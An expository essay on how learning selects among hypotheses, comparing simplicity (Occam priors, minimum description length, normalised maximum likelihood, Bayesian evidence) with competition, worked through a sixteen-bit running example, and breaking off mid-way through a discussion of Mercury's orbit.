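# Simplicity and competition among hypotheses as accounts of what learning selects

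## Learning as a choice among hypotheses that fit the data

Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science often treat learning from data as a choice among hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule or program that assigns probabilities to data, including data nobody has seen yet. A straight line through a scatter of points, with some allowance for noise, is a hypothesis, and so is a trained neural network that outputs a probability for every possible next word. The learner has some observations and must decide which hypotheses to rely on to predict more.

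Many hypotheses fit any finite set of data equally well but disagree about what comes next, so learning must select among them partly by something other than fit. On one account, learning selects simple hypotheses. On another, it selects the winners of a competition in which hypotheses gain or lose influence according to how well they predict. The two accounts largely answer different questions, and sixteen bits of data are enough to show how they are related.

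### A running example

Take the sequence 0101010110101010. Zeros and ones alternate except in the middle, where two 1s stand side by side. What should a learner expect as the 17th bit? Suppose it has three kinds of hypothesis to work with:

- A fair coin, which gives 0 and 1 even odds every time.
- Alternation, which gives the first bit even odds and then gives probability 0.9 to each later bit differing from the one before.
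- Lookup tables. Each table lists sixteen bits, predicts them with certainty, and gives even odds from the 17th bit on. There are 65,536 of these, one for every possible list.

Exactly one lookup table matches the data. It fits perfectly, because it gave probability 1 to every bit that occurred, but it predicts the 17th bit no better than the coin does. Alternation fits less well, because it gave the repeated 1 in ninth place a probability of only 0.1 and every other bit a probability below 1. But it predicts that the 17th bit will be a 1 with probability 0.9.

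Log loss measures how well a hypothesis fits the data. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the hypothesis assigns to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is 0 for an event with probability 1, 1 bit for probability 1/2, about 0.15 bits for 0.9 and about 3.32 bits for 0.1. Losses add up along a sequence because probabilities multiply. Alternation therefore has a loss of 1 bit for the first place, 14 × 0.152 bits for the fourteen changes and 3.32 bits for the repeat, which comes to 6.45 bits. The coin has a loss of 16 bits on the same sequence.

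A learner can use Bayes's rule to combine fit with other criteria. The prior is a hypothesis's weight before the data, the likelihood is the probability it gave to the data, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. The rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In this example, the coin starts with weight 1/2, alternation with 1/4, and the tables split the remaining 1/4 equally. These weights reflect how many bits it takes to write each hypothesis down (1 for the coin, 2 for alternation, 18 for a table).

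| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Log loss (bits) | Posterior | Probability of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 0.000015 | 16 | 0.27% | 0.5 |
| Alternation | 1/4 | 0.0114 | 6.45 | 99.6% | 0.9 |
| The matching table | 1/262,144 | 1 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.5 |
| The other 65,535 tables together | just under 1/4 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.5 |

None of this proves that alternation is right. A fair coin has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing this exact sequence, the same as for any other sequence of this length. If the source is a fair coin, a learner who relies on the alternation hypothesis will lose an average of about 1.74 bits on each future bit, compared with 1 under the coin hypothesis.

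### Why the data cannot choose alone

When only the first eight bits, 01010101, had arrived, 256 lookup tables fitted them perfectly. Of these, 128 had a 0 in ninth place and 128 had a 1. The ninth bit eliminated half of them, and the remaining tables split evenly over the tenth. So a learner who keeps every table that fits, and has no reason to favour any of them, discards half the remaining tables with each new bit but never gets better than even odds on the next one.

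Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several hypotheses that differ about cases not yet seen. It arises with rules other than lookup tables. For example, a rule that behaves like alternation up to the sixteenth bit, and from then on predicts that each bit will repeat the last, fits the data exactly as well as alternation but gives probability 0.9 to a 0 as the 17th bit. The same holds for classifiers, functions that assign a label to every possible input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a picture. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, note that there are always any number of classifiers that fit the data perfectly and behave differently on new inputs. They regard modern neural networks, which often fit their training data without error, as a textbook case.

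A learner that predicts anything must therefore have an inductive bias, a neutral term for whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's argument that a generalization identical to the training examples cannot predict anything beyond them, which is the problem with the matching table. Mitchell listed simplicity as one useful bias, along with factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the data came from, the intended use of what is learned, and analogy with things learned earlier.

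Having a bias does not guarantee success, however. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* observes that at least one of the generalizations that fit the data gets every new case wrong. A learner whose bias led it to that generalization could do worse than a learner with no bias. The no-free-lunch theorems make the need for some bias precise.

### Overfitting

A hypothesis overfits when it fits the observed data much better than it predicts new data from the same source, usually because it also fits accidental features of the sample. The matching table is the extreme case, losing nothing on the sixteen observed bits and a full bit on each one after that. Alternation lost 0.40 bits per bit on the sample, which is a fair guide to its future loss of about 0.47 on average if the source alternates nine times in ten. The coin makes the opposite error, called underfitting. It loses 1 bit per bit on both the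 sample and new data because it misses a real pattern.

Hypotheses with adjustable parameters overfit in a less obvious way, which the psychologist Randy Gallistel showed with a small simulation in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*. He drew 100 samples of ten numbers each from an exponential distribution, then fitted both an exponential and a Weibull distribution to every sample, choosing the parameters that gave the highest likelihood. The Weibull fitted better on all 100. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull, which has an extra parameter for the shape of the curve, so the best Weibull always fits at least as well as the best exponential. Because the data came from an exponential, the Weibull's closer fit came from matching chance variation in each sample.

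The number of parameters does not fully explain why a wrong distribution can fit a sample better than the true one. Gallistel also drew samples from a normal distribution, which has two parameters like the Weibull, and the Weibull still fitted better almost half the time. The Weibull can skew to either side, so it can fit the slight skew that small samples often have by chance.

This flexibility is called capacity, which is how well a class of hypotheses can fit arbitrary data. The class of all 65,536 lookup tables has the maximum capacity on sixteen bits, because it contains a match for every string. Capacity is a property of the class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that it can differ from the complexity of the members. For example, ten lookup tables fixed before the data arrive are each as long as any other lookup table, but together they can match at most ten of the 65,536 possible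 strings, so the class has low capacity. A claim that a learner prefers simplicity may refer to simple classes or to simple hypotheses, and the arguments for the two are quite different.

### Picking a winner and shifting weight

"Selection" is also ambiguous. A learner may pick one hypothesis and discard the rest, as a scientist does when adopting a theory. Or it may keep them all, shift weight among them as data arrive, and predict with the weighted average.

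In the running example, the two procedures end with nearly the same forecast. A learner who picks alternation gives probability 0.9 to a 1 in 17th place, and one who averages by posterior weight gives it 0.898. Their forecasts differed more in the middle of the sequence. After eight bits of unbroken alternation, alternation held 95% of the weight, but the repeated 1 in ninth place cut that to 80%. The averaging learner was therefore more cautious about the tenth bit, giving 0.82 to another change, while a learner who had already picked alternation would have given 0.9. The next seven bits raised alternation's weight to over 99%.

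The population geneticist George Price tried to bring both procedures under one definition. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971, Price (1995) contrasted the older sense of selection, picking a subset from a set, with Darwin's, in which offspring are new individuals and nobody does any picking. He illustrated his definition with a row of flasks holding solutions of different concentrations. Someone pours a different fraction of each flask into a separate beaker, and selection has occurred if the fractions are non-randomly related to the concentrations. Price called each fraction, the amount afterwards divided by the amount before, a selection coefficient. It can exceed 1 when the thing selected can grow. Picking a single book from a bookcase is a limiting case, in which every other book has a coefficient of zero.

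Price listed experimental tests "selecting among rival hypotheses" as an instance of selection, and Bayes's rule fits his scheme if the amounts are the hypotheses' weights. Over the sixteen bits, alternation's weight grew about fourfold, the coin's shrank to about a two-hundredth of its initial value, and the matching table's grew by a factor of 348. By Price's measure, the coefficient of growth, the table did far better than alternation, but it started with so little weight that it still finished with only about a tenth of one per cent of the total.

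### Excluding hypotheses and ranking them

A learner can favor some hypotheses by ruling others out before it sees any data, or by allowing the others but ranking them lower. Machine-learning researchers call the first restriction bias and the second preference bias. In the running example, a restriction excluded the rule that alternates for sixteen bits and then repeats, and the lookup tables were allowed but placed far down the ranking.

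Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restriction is unnecessary and probably undesirable, and illustrates the alternative with polynomials. To stop a curve from wiggling through every point, the traditional remedy is to allow only low-order polynomials, such as straight lines and parabolas. Wilson instead allows a high order and charges for using it. The learner minimises

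loss = −log p(data | w) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient on the j-th power of x. The first term measures misfit. The second is a penalty that gets steeper with each higher power, so the learner uses high powers only where they improve the fit by more than they cost. If the data lie on a straight line, the straight line wins, although any number of wilder curves pass through the same points.

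Wilson compared a second-order polynomial with penalised and unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomials on three curve-fitting problems of differing complexity, using training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case. Three small problems are a limited test, but the result makes sense in Bayesian terms. Excluding a hypothesis gives it a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the data. A penalty instead ranks hypotheses, and one with even a tiny positive prior can recover if the data favour it strongly enough. The learner must still choose the ranking, and a poor choice leaves it overfitting again.

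### Simplicity

A ranking that puts simple hypotheses first is usually called Ockham's razor, after the 14th-century philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Aristotle had already preferred demonstrations that need fewer postulates, other things being equal, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity*, modern versions of the razor have only a tenuous connection with Ockham. Sober (2026) recounts in *Ockham's Razor* that Newton put a rule against superfluous causes into his *Principia* and defended it in an unpublished manuscript on the ground that God made the laws of nature. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys gave the razor a mathematical form in 1921, when they proposed that simpler equations should get higher prior probabilities. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable.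 In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a formula that uses a model's fit and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how accurately it will predict.

Two ambiguities run through that history. First, a theory may be simple in how it is stated or in what it says exists, and these can conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune, then an unseen planet, they added an object to their account of the world but kept the laws of motion simple. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a code fixed beforehand, measures simplicity of statement. Second, the razor may give a reason to believe the simpler theory or only a reason to work with it for now, and the latter is much easier to defend.

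### Competition

The competition account comes mainly from biology and economics. Frank and Fox, in *The Inductive Theory of Natural Selection*, describe natural selection as in essence trial-and-error learning: trying several approaches, dropping those that fail, favouring those that work, adding some new ones and testing again. Frank (1997), in *The Design of Adaptive Systems*, applies the same scheme to learning within one organism, which generates variant ideas or behaviours and passes them through selective filters. Neither description involves simplicity. Both add new candidates, which the Bayesian calculation above does not do. In the running example, every hypothesis was present from the start, and the data only moved weight among them.

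The two accounts are compatible, since simplicity can set the prior odds of the hypotheses and competition can then determine the outcome. The matching table fitted the sixteen bits 87 times better than alternation did, but the prior odds were 65,536 to 1 in favour of alternation, so alternation remains ahead by about 750 to 1.

If all 65,538 hypotheses instead start with equal weight, with no preference for simplicity, the same competition leaves the matching table with 98.9% of the weight after sixteen bits, and the forecast for the 17th is barely better than a coin toss. If the alternation continues, each further change multiplies alternation's weight by 0.9 and the table's by 0.5, so alternation has the most weight after eight more changes. In this case, then, the simplicity preference made alternation dominate sooner, and competition alone would have produced the same result later, provided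 that alternation was among the hypotheses.

The simplicity of a learned hypothesis is therefore weak evidence about how the learner selected it. In an example from Price, a prospector picks out ore samples by their visible gold. If silver happens to occur alongside gold, the samples will be rich in silver too, though the prospector never looked for it. A learner that ends up with simple hypotheses may have ranked them by simplicity from the start, or it may equally have selected only for predictive success in a world where the simple hypotheses happened to predict well.

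## Scoring hypotheses by description length

The prior weights in the running example came from the number of bits needed to write down each hypothesis, and log loss is also measured in bits. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle (MDL), which is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum of these two numbers. The sum is the length of a message that states the hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data compactly.

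The idea behind MDL is that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, by Peter Grünwald, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and a code designed for that imbalance shortens it to about 7,200 bits.

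### Probabilities and code lengths

A code assigns each thing someone might want to describe a string of bits, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where each one ends. Suppose the codewords for a, b and c are 0, 10 and 01. This is not a prefix code, and the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca". Changing the codeword for c to 11 removes the ambiguity.

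Short codewords are in limited supply. A codeword of length L uses up every longer string that begins with it, which is a fraction 2^−L of all long strings, and no two codewords in a prefix code can use up the same string. So the fractions cannot add up to more than 1:

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

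Probabilities are limited in the same way, since they must add up to 1. Any code therefore gives probabilities P(x) = 2^−L(x), perhaps with a little probability left over. Any probability distribution also gives a code with lengths L(x) = −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits. An outcome with probability 1/4 gets 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets 10. A code can treat a whole dataset as one item, so rounding adds less than one bit in total. Theorists therefore ignore the rounding and allow fractional lengths such as 6.45 bits.

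The log loss of a hypothesis is the length of the data in the code that corresponds to that hypothesis. If the data come from a distribution P, no code has a shorter average length than the code with lengths −log₂ P. But a learner can use this code without believing that P produced the data.

The hypotheses in the running example need codewords too. One suitable prefix code gives the coin 0, alternation 10, and each lookup table 11 followed by the sixteen bits it lists. Each table's codeword is 18 bits long, with two bits to indicate that a table follows and sixteen to specify which of the 65,536 it is. The Kraft sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 65,536/262,144 = 1, so nobody could shorten one codeword without lengthening another.

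### The two-part code

Rissanen's original version of MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when the hypothesis supplies the code.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Alternation | 2 | 6.45 | 8.45 |
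| The matching table | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The two-part total is 8.55 bits shorter for alternation than for the coin. If the prior is 2^−L(H), minimising this total is equivalent to maximising prior times likelihood, so the difference corresponds to posterior odds of about 375 to 1 (2^8.55) for alternation.

A lookup table never has the shortest total under this code. Its total is always 18 bits and the coin's is always 17, because both include all sixteen bits of the sequence. The table's hypothesis contains them, while the coin's total adds them after the hypothesis. Alternation has a shorter total than the coin on any sequence with three repeats or fewer. Each repeat in place of a change adds 3.17 bits, and a fourth would bring the total to 17.96.

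Random sequences rarely have short descriptions. Only 32 of the 65,536 possible sequences have a total of 8.45 bits or less: the two unbroken alternations and the thirty sequences with a single repeat. In general, a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of the sequences of a given length by k bits or more, so the chance that it shortens a run of coin tosses by at least 20 bits is less than one in a million. This holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, because afterwards anyone could design a code that represents the observed sequence with the single bit 1.

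### The cost of a fitted parameter

The alternation hypothesis had its probability of change set in advance at 0.9. Learners usually have to estimate such numbers from the data, and the description must then include the estimate, which raises the question of how many digits it should have.

Suppose a hypothesis has one adjustable parameter, there are n data points, and the learner rounds the parameter to a multiple of some small step δ. Writing it down takes about log₂(1/δ) bits, so a finer step costs more. A coarser step moves the parameter further from its best-fitting value and makes the data longer. The loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small error of size δ adds an amount proportional to δ² for each data point. The total extra cost is about

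log₂(1/δ) + c·n·δ²,

where c depends on the hypothesis. This is smallest when δ is proportional to 1/√n. The second term is then a constant, and the first is log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, plus another constant. With k parameters, the cost is about (k/2) log₂ n bits.

The statistical error in an estimate from n data points is also of the order of 1/√n, so further digits would mostly record noise. Grünwald compares this with a simpler code that states a frequency as an exact count. An event can occur from 0 to n times in n observations, so the count takes log₂(n + 1) bits, about twice as many as necessary.

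The number of bits needed to state each parameter grows slowly, from 5 at a thousand data points to 10 at a million. A parameter that captures a real pattern shortens the description of the data by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of data points. For example, if a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses, a bias of 0.51 saves only 0.29 bits compared with a fair coin, which is less than the 5 bits needed to state the parameter. If heads continue at the same rate for 100,000 tosses, the bias saves 29 bits and takes 8 to state.

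The same reasoning can choose the degree of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and one of degree n − 1 can pass through n points exactly. A curve does not assign probabilities by itself, but Grünwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, explains how to turn squared error into a code length. If the noise around the curve is normal with a known standard deviation σ, the length of the data in bits is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ² ln 2, plus a constant that is the same for every polynomial. Suppose 100 points are scattered around a cubic curve with σ = 1, and the best polynomial of each degree leaves the errors shown here:

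| Degree | Coefficients | Sum of squared errors | Bits for the errors | Bits for the coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 160 | 115.4 | 6.6 | 122.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 108.2 | 10.0 | 118.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 69.2 | 13.3 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 95 | 68.5 | 16.6 | 85.1 |

The fourth-degree polynomial fits slightly better than the cubic, so its errors take 0.7 fewer bits to encode, but its extra coefficient takes 3.3 bits. With 100 points, an extra coefficient shortens the total description only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 4.6σ². A coefficient that fits only noise reduces it by σ² on average.

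The polynomial degree that MDL selects is not an estimate of how complex the world is. Grünwald gives the example of data from an exponential curve, which is not a polynomial of any degree. As the data accumulate, MDL selects higher degrees, and the selected polynomials get closer to the curve.

Statisticians often use the same formula under the name Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978. The BIC scores a class of hypotheses by k ln n − 2 ln(maximum likelihood). Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts this to the log loss of the best-fitting member plus (k/2) log₂ n bits. Akaike's formula adds a fixed 1.44 bits per parameter regardless of the amount of data, so it penalizes each parameter less than the BIC does when there are eight or more data points.

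The (k/2) log₂ n formula depends on the number of parameters but not on what they do, and it omits constants that can matter in small samples. Grünwald also warns that it is generally valid only when k is much smaller than n, which excludes neural networks with more parameters than data points.

### One code for a whole class

Grünwald calls the two-part version of MDL "crude" because it leaves the length of a hypothesis to the user's choice of code. The theory determines L(D|H), but alternation takes 2 bits to describe only because of the code chosen above. If another code gave it 30 bits, its total would be 36.45 bits, longer than the coin's.

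For many kinds of hypotheses, even a badly chosen code will eventually lead to the true hypothesis, provided the code includes it and stays the same as the sample grows. How much data this takes depends on the code. If the code can change with the sample size, the guarantee fails. For example, a learner could assign codewords only to lookup tables exactly as long as the current sample, and would then overfit no matter how much data arrived.

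Two-part codes are also wasteful, because they contain several descriptions of the same data. The sixteen bits can be described through the coin, alternation or the matching table, but the sender uses only the shortest description. Adding the probabilities corresponding to all three reduces the code length from 8.450 bits to 8.444. The saving is trivial here, but it can be larger when many neighbouring parameter values fit about equally well.

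In Rissanen's later theory, the code doesn't name a member of the class. Ideally, a single code would describe every dataset as briefly as the class member that fits it best, but the Kraft inequality makes this impossible. One example is the class of alternation hypotheses whose probability of change can be anything from 0 to 1. The running example has 14 changes out of a possible 15, so its best setting is 14/15, with a log loss of 6.30 bits. If each of the 65,536 possible sequences is given its probability under its own best setting, the probabilities add up to 5.55, but a code requires a sum of at most 1.

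The remedy is to divide by the sum. This gives the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution:

P_NML(D) = P(D | best member for D) / Σ P(D′ | best member for D′),

where D′ ranges over all the datasets that could have occurred. In bits, the length of the data is the log loss of the best member plus the logarithm of the sum. Rissanen called this length the stochastic complexity of the data relative to the class. The second term is the parametric complexity of the class. For adjustable alternation, it is log₂ 5.55, or 2.47 bits.

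Parametric complexity puts a number on capacity, because the sum is larger when the class can fit more datasets well. To compare classes, the sender still has to name one, and Grünwald's rule is to treat them as equally as possible. With four classes, each name takes 2 bits:

| Class | Bits to name the class | Log loss of the best member | Parametric complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 | 16 | 0 | 18 |
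| Alternation with probability 0.9 | 2 | 6.45 | 0 | 8.45 |
| Alternation with adjustable probability | 2 | 6.30 | 2.47 | 10.77 |
| All lookup tables | 2 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

Every sequence has a table that gives it probability 1, so the sum for the tables is 65,536 and the complexity is 16 bits. The class as a whole is equivalent to a fair coin for sixteen bits of data. The low-capacity class of ten different tables has a complexity of only log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

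Adjustable alternation includes the fixed version as a special case, but its better fit to these data saves only 0.15 bits, much less than the bits needed to describe its extra complexity. If the source changed only seven times in ten, the fixed version would use about 0.22 more bits than the correct setting to encode each bit of data, and the adjustable version would soon give a shorter total description.

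The case for NML rests on regret, which is a learner's total loss minus that of a competitor, here the best member of the class chosen with hindsight. NML has the same regret on every dataset, equal to the parametric complexity. Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that any other code has a larger regret on at least one dataset. NML therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, and the argument does not assume that any member of the class is true.

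For well-behaved classes with k parameters, the complexity is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish nearby parameter values. The first term contains the cost derived earlier. The second does not depend on n and reflects the form of the hypotheses. For adjustable alternation, the formula comes to ½ log₂ n + 0.33 with n = 15 possible changes, which is 2.28 bits compared with the exact 2.47.

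The second term can distinguish classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes a comparison by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt of two psychological laws that relate the physical intensity x of a stimulus, such as light, to its perceived intensity y. Stevens's law is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. They generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of them, although it was the wrong one. The BIC penalizes the two laws equally, but NML penalizes Stevens's more because it can fit more patterns. Gallistel's Weibull distribution had a similar advantage over the normal.

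The sum in NML is often difficult to compute, and for many ordinary classes it is infinite, even for normal distributions with a known spread and an unrestricted mean. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a general solution, which multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" before finding the best parameter values. If the learner is lucky and the data fit the values this function favours, it predicts well from a small sample; otherwise it needs more data.

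A luckiness function resembles a prior, but it need not add up to 1 or represent anyone's beliefs. Grünwald and Roos give the example of choosing which of m variables to use for a prediction. One code specifies how many variables are in use and then which ones. With 100 candidates, specifying a set of 3 takes 24 bits, and specifying a set of 50 takes 103. A learner can use this code while believing that most of the variables matter, hoping that a few will be enough to predict well.

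The theory therefore makes description lengths less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness remains. When the complexity is finite without a luckiness function and the user has no relevant knowledge, Grünwald and Roos recommend treating all parameter values equally. Otherwise somebody must choose a luckiness function, and they acknowledge that this choice is often partly subjective.

### Predicting each item from those before it

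Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid independently found another way to code data, which Dawid called prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The learner fits the class to the data so far, predicts the next item, observes it, and fits again. The log losses of these predictions add up to a code length. A receiver who already has the earlier items can repeat the calculations, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the parameters.

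For adjustable alternation, a good rule sets the probability of a change to

(changes so far + ½) / (changes and repeats so far + 1).

In the running example, the first bit adds 1 bit to the loss. The rule then assigns a change a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.75 after one change and 0.83 after two. After seven changes in a row, it assigns 0.94 to another, so the repeat at the ninth bit adds 4 bits. The probability of a change then drops to 0.83 and climbs back to 0.9 by the last bit. The total loss is 8.65 bits, close to the 8.77 from NML.

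Without the added ½, the rule would use the observed frequency of changes, which was 100% just before the ninth bit. The repeat would then have had probability zero and infinite loss.

No term in this calculation penalises complexity, but the total is 2.35 bits more than the loss of the best setting chosen with hindsight. The extra bits arise because the learner has to make predictions before it has a good estimate. After m observations, the estimate is off by about 1/√m, which adds an average of roughly 1/(2m ln 2) bits to the next loss. Summing this over n observations gives about ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, the same number that came from rounding.

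If classes of hypotheses compete only on how well they have predicted data they had not yet seen, those with more parameters to learn start at a disadvantage, so competition favors simplicity without anyone imposing that preference. Grünwald and Roos describe MDL as choosing the class whose prediction strategy has the smallest total loss. They compare it to cross-validation, in which a learner fits a hypothesis on some of the data and tests it on the rest, except that in MDL the test data always come after the data used for fitting.

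However, prediction does not penalise every kind of complexity. The matching lookup table has no parameters to learn, so if each table counted as a separate class, this one would win with a loss of zero. Grünwald likewise points out that, given an infinite list of classes with one hypothesis each, a learner who spends no bits on naming a class will always choose one that overfits. The score must therefore still include the 18 bits for naming a table, based on a code or prior that the learner fixed in advance.

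The known guarantees for the prequential code are also weaker than those for NML. General proofs of the (k/2) log₂ n overhead assume that the data come from some member of the class, and they establish the overhead on average or with probability 1, not for every dataset.

The codes usually give similar results. Grünwald and Roos report that for many standard classes, well-designed two-part, prequential and NML codes all have a regret of (k/2) log₂ n plus a constant, though the prequential result holds only in the weaker sense. The code based on the marginal likelihood also has a regret of this form. The marginal likelihood is the probability a class gives the data, averaged over the class's parameters according to their prior. With Harold Jeffreys's prior, the difference between this code and NML vanishes as the sample grows. For a single unknown probability, the rule with the added ½ is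 exactly the marginal-likelihood code with that prior.

### Minimum message length and the meaning of a prior

Ten years before Rissanen's first paper on MDL, Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a similar method, which became known as minimum message length (MML). It also minimises the length of a message that states a hypothesis and then the data. Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by 1978 but, according to Grünwald, developed his own ideas mostly independently.

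MML and MDL treat priors differently. In MML, the prior represents what the user believes about the source of the data, and it determines the length of each hypothesis. Rissanen, who developed MDL, did not assume that the data came from any of the distributions under consideration. He saw a hypothesis as a way of describing regularities in the data, and considered a code for hypotheses good if it kept descriptions short even in the worst case. MML also encodes the parameters in the first part of the message, each with the precision that makes the whole message shortest. Modern MDL practitioners prefer a one-part code when the parameters are not themselves of interest.

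The disagreement can change which hypothesis wins. Suppose someone with long experience of similar sources believes that half are fair coins and only one in 10,000 alternates. An MML user with this prior uses 13.3 bits to name alternation, for a total of 19.7 bits, and so chooses the coin, which totals 17. An MDL user who gives every class a name of equal length chooses alternation by a wide margin. If the belief is accurate, the coin is the more probable source. If it is badly wrong, the MML user will need more data to find the pattern, but four more changes would be enough here.

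## Prior weights that favour simple hypotheses

Whether a prior represents beliefs or only a choice of code, Bayes's rule uses it in the same way. To compare two hypotheses, or two classes of hypotheses, the rule multiplies two ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A preference for simplicity can enter through the prior odds or the likelihood ratio. The physicist David MacKay, in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003), points out that a learner can put it into the prior odds, on grounds of taste or past experience, but often doesn't need to. Even with equal prior odds, the likelihood ratio tends to favour the less flexible of two classes that both fit the data.

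### Weights from description lengths

An Occam prior gives a hypothesis with an L-bit description a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. If one hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than another, it must give the data 1,024 times as high a probability as the other does for their final weights to be equal.

In the running example, multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood gives 0.00286 for alternation, 0.0000076 for the coin and 0.0000038 for the matching table. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior weights of 99.6%, 0.27% and 0.13%.

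The matching table's prior weight is tiny mainly because 65,536 tables share their class's weight, rather than because the prior favours another class. The tables as a class start with 1/4, the same as alternation. If a learner instead gives each of the three classes a weight of 1/3, alternation still finishes with 99.7%. Taken together, the tables predict the sixteen bits no better than the coin does, even though one of them fits perfectly.

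### The penalty on flexible models

The same thing happens with adjustable parameters. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times, and a learner compares two classes with equal prior odds. In one class the coin is fair. In the other it has an unknown bias p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The fair coin gives any particular sequence a probability of 2^−20. For a sequence with k heads, the marginal likelihood of the unknown bias is

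∫ pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ dp = 1 / (21 × C(20, k)),

where C(20, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. In other words, the unknown bias gives the same probability, 1/21, to every possible number of heads. The fair coin concentrates its probability around ten.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Probability under the fair coin | Probability under the unknown bias | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 3.4 to 1 for the fair coin |
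| 14 | 3.7% | 4.8% | 1.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 16 | 0.46% | 4.8% | 10 to 1 for the unknown bias |

The fair coin has the higher marginal likelihood for any number of heads from 7 to 13. With 11 heads, a bias of 0.55 makes the data 1.1 times as probable as a fair coin does, so choosing by best fit would favour the unknown-bias hypothesis. But that hypothesis's marginal likelihood also averages in biases such as 0.1 and 0.9, which give these data almost no probability.

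MacKay writes the marginal likelihood, which he calls the evidence, as the likelihood of the best-fitting parameter value multiplied by an "Occam factor". This factor is roughly the range of values that are plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range that was plausible before. For 16 heads, the best bias is 0.8, which fits 47 times better than a fair coin. Multiplying by the Occam factor of 0.22 gives the odds of about 10 to 1. The penalty is therefore larger when a parameter could have taken a wide range of values or needs fine tuning to fit the data, and counting parameters misses both effects.

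MacKay's best-known example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous number plus a fixed whole number. Another is that each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and c, d and e are fractions. Both can fit the sequence perfectly, but adding 4 predicts that the next two numbers are 15 and 19, while the cubic that fits predicts −19.9 and 1043.8.

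MacKay gives the two theories equal prior probabilities. He lets the starting number and the added number each be any integer from −50 to 50, so the data have a probability of 1 in 10,201 under the additive theory. For the cubic, he lets each fraction have a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. There are 5,050 ways to write each fraction, and only two or four of them give the right value. The data therefore have a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹² under the cubic theory, and the odds are about forty million to one in favour of the additive theory.

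MacKay acknowledges that this number depends on the ranges he chose. With the narrowest ranges that still include this cubic (numerators from −23 to 23 and denominators up to 11), the odds drop to about 1.4 million to one, still in favour of the additive theory.

He applies the same reasoning to coincidences. In a picture of a tree, part of a box is visible on each side of the trunk, at the same height and in the same colour. If there are two boxes, then on his assumptions their heights match by chance 1 time in 20, their colours match 1 time in 16, and each has an edge hidden behind something about 1 time in 2. Multiplying these probabilities gives odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of a single box.

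### Mercury's orbit

Jefferys and Berger, in *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, trace this form of the razor to Harold Jeffreys's work in the 1920s and 1930s and offer what they call an objective quantification of it. Their example is a real dispute over why Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The measured excess was 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with a standard error of 2. General relativity predicts about 43, with no adjustable parameters. A rival theory changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2 + ε. The right ε matches the measurement exactly, so the rival's best fit is better than relativity's by a factor of about 1.3.

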